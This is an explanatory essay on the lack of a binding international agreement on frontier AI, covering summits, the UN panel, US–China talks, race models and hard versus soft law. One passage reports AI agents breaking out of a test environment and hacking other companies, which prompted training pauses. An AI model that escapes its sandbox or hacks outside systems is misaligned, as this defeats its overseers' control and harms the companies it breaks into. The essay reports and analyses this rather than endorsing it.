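# Why there is no binding international agreement on frontier AI: computing power, model registries and incident reporting

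## Frontier AI and the international rules that exist so far

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and pledges through which states try to manage a technology that crosses their borders. Most of it dates from after November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Since then, governments have issued a series of declarations, the United Nations has founded a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, and the presidents of the United States and China have discussed AI at their 2026 summits.

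Very little of this creates law. A binding agreement is one between states that creates obligations under international law. A soft instrument is a declaration, code, standard or pledge that states or companies adopt without legal obligation. So far, every international text written specifically for the most powerful AI models is a soft instrument.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and translating a letter, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. A model that led the field two years ago may be an ordinary product today, so a legal definition based on particular abilities or a particular size will become outdated.

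Developers make such a model by training it. A program runs the model on a very large body of data and adjusts its internal numbers, over and over, until the output improves. All of this is arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its training compute. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second is a different quantity. It measures how fast a chip works, where training compute measures how much work the whole job took.)

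One chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips, running in parallel with no loss of efficiency, would finish in under twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips lose time waiting for one another.

That sum is why people who write rules for AI often focus on compute. Anyone can copy software, but a hundred thousand chips require a building and a power supply, and their seller knows where they were shipped. A government can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Researchers disagree about how well compute indicates how dangerous a model is.

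### Why the United States and China matter most

The United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates cited in the first report of the UN's scientific panel, published in July 2026 (dpa-AFX, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*). Companies from the same two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An international agreement would therefore cover nearly all frontier AI if both governments joined, even if no others did, but would leave out a large part of it if either stayed out.

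Country shares are only a rough guide to who controls computing power, because companies can rent it abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says that the best chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, and that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". In September, President Trump put the overall American lead in AI at a year or more and gave it as his reason for not opening American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

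Chinese developers are strong in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which export controls do not restrict. The Indian Express commentary *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that these models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of any regime that governs only Western developers. American firms use them too. Clément Delangue, co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company had turned to a Chinese model during a cyberattack because it came with fewer restrictions than comparable US tools.

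The two governments also regulate differently at home. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, while China has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The US government also now uses a different term from most other countries, calling AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.

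### The bodies that recur

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, a mandate to maintain international peace and security, and the power to impose binding measures. It held its first meeting on AI in 2023. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, mostly makes recommendations, but it can also create new bodies. In 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

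The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms and answer to no government, institution or company, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The idea for the panel came from an earlier UN advisory body on AI. When the panel first met, by video, Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that their mandate was "intentionally broad", from frontier systems to effects that societies already feel (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel assesses evidence but does not write rules or inspect anybody.

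The UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The report's central dilemma, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act if they wait for firm proof. The panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Although there is no binding treaty, the panel found that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist worldwide, and that hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive assessment in 2027.

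The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the panel's political counterpart, an annual meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and civil society. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the panel's report as its scientific basis. The Dialogue has no power to bind the countries that take part, but its strength is how many it includes. Guterres later said that 111 of them had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

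Two older, smaller groups have also worked on AI rules, and China belongs to neither. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. The G7, made up of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

The AI summit series is separate from all of these organisations, and each host government sets its own agenda. The 2023 Bletchley summit was about the risks of frontier models, while the later meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi focused increasingly on innovation, access and development. The summits left one technical legacy, the AI safety institutes that several governments founded to test advanced models. These public bodies formed a network in 2024, which has since been renamed the International Network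 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". It is meant to make test methods and results comparable between countries, which any future agreement would need, but it sets no rules for developers.

### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The United States, China and India all signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier AI risks. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China and India signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed 58 states as signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, while Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* counted 61 countries. Vice President J. D. Vance warned at the summit against regulation that could hold the technology back. The British objection was nearly the opposite,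 as a government spokesman complained that the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, which is plausible but still a guess.

A year later, in New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration. Its main practical products, including a shared library of tools and benchmarks, were expressly voluntary and non-binding, as Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reported.

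During the opening week of the General Assembly in autumn 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to the UN's technology envoy in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. On 23 September France convened the Security Council to hear Bengio, Delangue and the heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Britain and France wanted governments to take charge, and France also called for an international framework. The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, opposed any global regulatory scheme and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good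 practice. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejects any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation, but China, like the United States, did not sign a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models.

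The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI but still deals directly with Beijing. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the Washington meeting, they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China had promised more cooperation on AI but that there was no major breakthrough. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

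In the table, "binds" means that the text creates obligations under international law for the states that join it.

| Date | Event or text | Who joined | Who stayed out | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states, including the United States, China and India, and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit: a leaders' declaration and safety commitments by companies | Ten states and the EU; 16 companies at launch | China (from the leaders' declaration) | No |
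| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights opens for signature | 12 states, including the United States, and the EU by February 2025 | China | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 states, including China and India, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | 88 countries and international organisations | More than 100 of the UN's 193 members | No |
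| May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Beijing | United States, China | All others (bilateral) | No |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report and first Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; governments, companies and civil society at the Dialogue | Dialogue open to every UN member | No |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council meeting on AI | The council's 15 members | Not applicable (a debate) | No |
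| Late September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | United States, China | All others (bilateral) | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Nine states and nine companies on the first published list | United States, China | No |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Shenzhen | United States, China | All others (bilateral) | No |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown summit, Barbados: Call to Action | The hosts, the UN and Barbados, issued it | No known commitment from the United States or China | No |

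Only the Council of Europe convention has a "yes" in the last column. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on how large a model anyone may train. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 13 signatories five months after the convention opened for signature, but signing alone does not make a state a party.

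### What does not exist

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits training compute. States have not agreed to cap the compute used in a single training run or a country's total training compute, or to tell one another when a developer crosses a compute threshold.

There is also no global model registry, an official record to which developers everywhere must supply specified information about their models. China keeps registries of algorithms under its own law, and the EU has binding AI legislation, but each is the law of one jurisdiction.

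No multilateral agreement obliges states to report serious AI incidents to one another. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The US–China channel would link only two governments, and VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's description of it on 10 November left open whether it was working yet. The signatories of the Paris Call recognised only the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

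At Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states to start work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and he repeated the request to the Security Council the next day. His technology envoy had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

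## What counts as a coordination failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties rank below another outcome they could reach by acting together. For example, two fishing fleets might empty a lake even though both would have preferred to catch less and preserve the stock. Game theorists often use the term more narrowly, for players stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player gains by changing course alone. The broad sense suits AI treaties better because it also covers cases in which each government would prefer to carry on while its rival holds back.

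On this definition, anyone who calls the lack of a treaty on frontier AI a coordination failure has to show that the governments concerned would prefer some particular agreement to what they have now, and that they could get it. An agreement that everybody wants can still be impossible to get, for instance if no party can check whether the others comply.

### Four ways to end up without a treaty

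Suppose that two states can each race ahead with AI or hold back. If both prefer a race to mutual restraint, they are in a deadlock. They sign no agreement because neither wants one, and this is not a coordination failure, even if outsiders dislike the result.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Promises do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. The states need some way to remove the gain from cheating.

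In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Applied to AI, each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and would race if it were not. Good evidence of the other side's intentions could be enough for both to hold back, and a failure to cooperate is a coordination failure in the narrow sense too.

In a bargaining dispute, both states want an agreement but disagree on its terms. One might prefer to cap the size of a single training run and the other to cap a country's total computing power, because each favors the cap that would hurt its rival more.

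It matters which of these is going on, because reassuring a government does not help in a deadlock. The answer may also differ between kinds of agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to games in which players mainly need to choose the same option. If that is roughly right, a limit on training compute is harder to agree on than a common format for a model registry, and failure to agree on one is weak evidence about the prospects of the other.

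### One race at four levels of risk

An invented example shows how much depends on the risk. Each side gains 2 from fast progress. A side that races alone gains a further 3, and its rival loses 3. A disaster costs each side 100, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if both race and 0.6p if only one does. If both hold back, each scores 0. The other expected payoffs are:

- Both race: 2 − 100p for each.
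- One races alone: 5 − 60p for the side that races, and −3 − 60p for the side that holds back.

| p | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4.4 | −3.6 | 1 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0 | 2 | −6 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −9 | −8 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 0 | −7 | −15 | −18 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

At 1%, both sides score 1 by racing together and 0 by holding back together, so a treaty to hold back would leave both worse off. At 5%, mutual racing scores −3, and both would prefer to avoid it. But a side can score 2 by racing if it expects its rival to hold back, and if it expects its rival to race, it scores −3 by racing too and −6 by holding back.

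At a 10% risk, a state no longer gains by racing alone, which scores −1 against 0 for mutual restraint. If its rival races, it still does slightly better by racing too, at −8 against −9. Each state should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. That threshold is 78% at a 9% risk and only 8% at a 12% risk. At 20%, trust no longer matters, because adding to the danger by racing would leave a state worse off even if its rival races.

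The game changes at three points: 2%, about 8.3% and 12.5%. These figures come from made-up payoffs and are no guide to the real risk. What carries over is that a fairly small change in p, well within the range over which informed people disagree, turns one game into another. Two governments that want exactly the same things can therefore disagree about which game they are playing because they disagree about the risk. (The size of the loss matters in the same way. A disaster twice as bad has the same effect as one twice as likely.)

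Suppose Washington puts the risk, p, at 1% and Beijing puts it at 10%. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint but races too because it knows Washington will not hold back. The two have missed a better outcome by Beijing's estimate, but not by Washington's. If Beijing's estimate is right, Washington has misjudged the risk, and trust-building and verification will not correct that error, though evidence about the risk might.

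The example's other numbers also affect which game results. If a lone racer causes 0.3p of risk instead of 0.6p, the 10% case becomes a game of chicken, in which each side most wants to race alone but would rather let the other race alone than have both race.

Whether the deadlock between the two racers in the 1% case is a coordination failure also depends on who counts as a party. Bystander countries gain nothing from the race but would also lose 100 in a disaster, so each expects to lose 1. Three of them together expect to lose 3, which is more than the racers' combined gain of 2, so they could in principle pay the racers to stop and still be better off. Trade penalties would also change the payoffs.

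### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that international cooperation usually begins with a bargaining problem and goes on to an enforcement problem, whatever the subject. States can nearly always write a treaty in many ways, and they must settle on one before they can enforce it. Fearon therefore argued that it was a mistake to ask which simple game best describes arms control, trade or the environment, as political scientists had done for much of the 1980s and 1990s.

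Bargaining and enforcement affect each other. Earlier theorists had stressed the "shadow of the future", meaning how much states care about later dealings with each other. The more they care, the easier an agreement is to enforce, because a state that cheats today will suffer retaliation for years. Fearon pointed out that caring about the future also makes bargaining harder. If a treaty will last for decades, its terms matter more, and a state may accept years without an agreement in the hope of getting better terms.

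The 5% case can illustrate both effects if we treat the payoffs as yearly and ignore the possibility that a disaster ends the game. Suppose one draft treaty freezes the present American lead and is worth +2 a year to the United States and −2 to China, while a second lets China catch up and reverses those figures. Either draft is better for both countries than mutual racing, which is worth −3 a year to each. If Beijing rejects the freeze and holds out for a year, it gets −3 instead of −2, a loss of only 1. If Washington then accepts the second draft, Beijing gets +2 instead of −2, a gain of 4 in every later year. Washington can make the same calculation about the second draft, and both countries race while they hold out.

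Uneven terms make a treaty harder to enforce as well as harder to sign. Suppose that cheating is discovered after a year, and that the treaty then collapses into a race. Under even terms, worth 0 to each side, complying is the better choice for any state that values next year at least 40% as much as this one. Under the freeze, China gets −2 for complying, so the threshold for China rises to 80%.

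Fearon also warned that the results of such games depend mostly on the assumptions about what the states prefer. Two governments could accept all the arithmetic above and still not think it describes their own preferences.

### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

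If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. Less hostility and fewer competitors both lower the risk in this case, but having fewer competitors can also raise concerns about monopoly.

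Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts more corners. This seems to count against proposals to share information on frontier models, although the teams in this model choose only once and cannot respond to what the others do.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes it. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone). At intermediate levels both racing and "pacing" are equilibria, and when the danger is high only pacing is. The sequence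 resembles the one in the table, though the model is different. Secrecy is harmful in this model because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Knowing how far a rival has got may tempt a team to cut corners in a single dash, but over a long race, seeing quickly what the rival is doing helps both hold back. The paper is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

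The table above doesn't account for states being unevenly matched. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every economically relevant field. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-take-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas predict a race if states consider the catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If this ratio is between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

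When one side is far ahead, another outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The frontrunner has enough of a lead to pause and does, while the laggard sees its one chance to overtake and races. The researchers believe that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Much of their evidence, such as expert letters, polls and the Bletchley summit, dates from 2023 and 2024, before the present US administration took office. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

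### What Washington and Beijing want

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what governments want. A state in a bargaining dispute has reason to overstate its willingness to race, and a state in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to praise restraint in the hope that its rival will hold back first.

The American statements fit a deadlock, at least on global limits. Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that rapid progress was no reason to pause development and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He urged other countries to legislate for themselves, as Americans would. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States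 would keep its lead over China and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He promised to be "very careful", but the article also reports that he continued to call AI fears a "hoax". If he sincerely believes that, he is at the top of the table, where racing is the better outcome for everyone.

The same government has nevertheless made deals with China on an incident channel and on military decisions. Washington evidently prefers some narrow, bilateral deals to no deal. It objects to limits on development and to anything that resembles a global regulator, but not to every kind of agreement.

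China's position looks more like a bargaining dispute. At the same meeting, Fu Cong asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, Hürriyet Daily News reported. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for using monopoly to preserve their technological edge in a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. The next day, Xi told Trump that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control.

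Beijing complains that American proposals would keep China behind. In September, Anthropic's Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down. *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called this an attempt to hold back China's AI development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, and pairs it with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explained. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". To Beijing, this looks much like the draft treaty that freezes the American lead.

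It is less clear whether China would accept a limit on even terms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to race. They think a race endangers the states in it, because a state may lose the race, stumble into war or lose control of the AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view of China. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with investments of over $53 billion. The announcement shows that a large Chinese firm wants to compete, but not that the state has decided to. China supports international rules in general, but it did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call, and there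 is little evidence that it would accept a specific limit on its own training runs.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

The laboratories describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The petition said that no single laboratory could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

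Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow the race without changing which side wins.

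Yet companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into at least two other companies. Anthropic then stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI did not consider itself locked in a race that would prevent it from slowing down. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace.

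Both companies published statements on 30 November. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

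OpenAI's statement proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Players in a stag hunt face the same uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. According to Business Standard, OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones.

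Critics think these measures are small or impossible to check. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the 14 days to a driver near a cliff in fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company had already told investors in October, before its stock-market listing, about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with major releases in September and November.

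The claim that no laboratory can slow down alone is therefore too strong. Laboratories can accept delays of weeks, especially after a frightening incident or when they are comfortably ahead, though no company has given up its place at the frontier. They may also benefit from doing so. Amodei says that candidates have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals become interested in a practice once they hear they have lost recruits over it.

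The gap between what Anthropic does alone and what it asks for may be the most informative figure. According to Tech Trenches, it has adopted a 14-day wait but wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Taken at face value, this means the company would accept four to six times as much restraint if its American rivals had to do the same. But asking for a law commits the company to little until the law passes, and a leading company might benefit from a rule that slows the whole field.

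### The case that no treaty is better than a bad one

Some opponents of an agreement do not regard its absence as a failure of any kind. For several reasons, they expect a real treaty to be worse than the one its supporters imagine.

One objection to government intervention in AI is that it would mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear this, and Fu Cong's charge of monopoly raises the same worry about countries. One reply is that the effect depends on how the rules are designed. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier restrains leaders and leaves followers free to catch up, whereas requiring costly audits of every developer would favor the leaders.

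Governments might also lock in a bad rule. Business Standard observes that there is no agreed measure of when a model is too capable to release, or of whether it is safe to use in training its successor. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A treaty that adopted the wrong measure could be hard to change, because every party would have to agree. Supporters of a treaty can propose expiry dates and scheduled reviews, though these also give each party a regular chance to renegotiate.

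A stronger objection is that coordination could concentrate power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition helps to prevent this. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the objection some support, since merging teams is one of its ways to make a race safer. A single supervised AI project might have fewer accidents but put far too much power in one place. But an unrestrained race does not reliably keep power dispersed. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could place itself above all the others.

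A state also risks keeping a treaty that its rival breaks. In the 5% case above, a state that holds back while its rival secretly races scores −6, compared with −3 if the two had never signed anything, so it would have been better off without a treaty. At 20%, the cheated state scores −15 with the treaty and −18 without it. Whether a broken treaty is worse than none therefore depends on the level of risk, as does which game the states are playing.

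These arguments are strongest against a cap on training compute, which could freeze the current ranking of companies and countries and would reward anyone who cheated successfully. They are much weaker against an agreement to report serious incidents, which would not require anyone to slow down.

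## Binding and voluntary agreements, and why governments choose voluntary ones

Governments that want an international agreement on AI can negotiate a treaty, issue a joint declaration or invite companies to sign a pledge. For frontier models, they have so far chosen only declarations and pledges. Whether that was sensible depends partly on what a binding text would have added.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

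The usual vocabulary comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which divides legal commitment between states into three components. Obligation is how strongly a commitment legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require, permit or forbid. Delegation is how much authority states give to a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to apply the rules and settle disputes.

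All three are matters of degree. Delegation is low when members merely consult one another, moderate when a body gathers information and monitors members, and high when a court can rule against them. A treaty that forbade its parties to allow any training run above 10^27 FLOP, and let an inspectorate rule on breaches, would rank high on every component. If the treaty instead required parties to "promote responsible development", the obligation would be just as legally binding, but a breach would be very hard to prove.

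"Hard law" usually means a text that ranks high on all three components, and "soft law" covers the many combinations below that, including vague treaties. The term "soft instrument", as defined earlier, is narrower and covers only texts that create no legal obligation. More of one component can also mean less of another. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision may go with low delegation, because the more exactly states write a rule, the less they leave for anyone else to decide.

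An agreement is binding if it legally obliges its parties, even if it has no verification or enforcement and does not change what they do. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 bound its parties to renounce war as an instrument of policy but provided no way to enforce this. The Basel standards for banks have no legal force of their own, yet many countries have written them into national law. Guzman (2003) treats the treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate tools, each of which makes the consequences of a violation worse for the violator. However, Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, draw on studies of private contracts to suggest that outside enforcement can weaken the parties' own willingness to cooperate.

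### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. By 23 October 2026, the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

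To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. Since the EU is not a member, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine. Even if four members had ratified on 1 December 2026, the convention would not have entered into force before April 2027.

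Signing does have some legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The same article reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, and governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI without having to change their laws immediately.

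The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature leaves out much of what an agreement on frontier models would have to cover. It excludes national defence entirely. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs for unreleased models would fall under the research exclusion, so the convention would cover little training compute even if every state ratified it.

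Parties also have wide latitude over private companies. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For other companies, they must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and each party declares how it will do this. Norway chose to apply the main principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this latitude a get-out clause. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the convention's effectiveness.

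Precision is low as well. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* says several provisions are worded as encouragement rather than as precisely drawn legal rights. The convention comes closest to limiting AI by requiring each party to assess for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban. As for delegation, a Conference of the Parties will receive national reports, the first within two years of joining, and may issue recommendations. Each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, but no international court will hear disputes. The parties are to settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means.

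### A binding law that is not an agreement

The EU's AI Act ranks much higher on all three components. It contains detailed duties and fines, and EU institutions can apply and interpret it. But the EU adopted it as legislation, under treaties that its member states had joined long before. American and Chinese companies must obey the act when they sell models in Europe, but it does not bind their governments.

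The act also affects how much the convention requires. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, note that the two texts reached their final form at almost the same time, in the summer of 2024. When the EU ratified the convention two years later, it declared that it would meet its obligations concerning private companies by implementing the AI Act. The convention therefore probably adds few duties for European companies today, although it could make their existing duties harder for the EU to repeal.

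### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 heads of government, researchers and executives, most of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign it.

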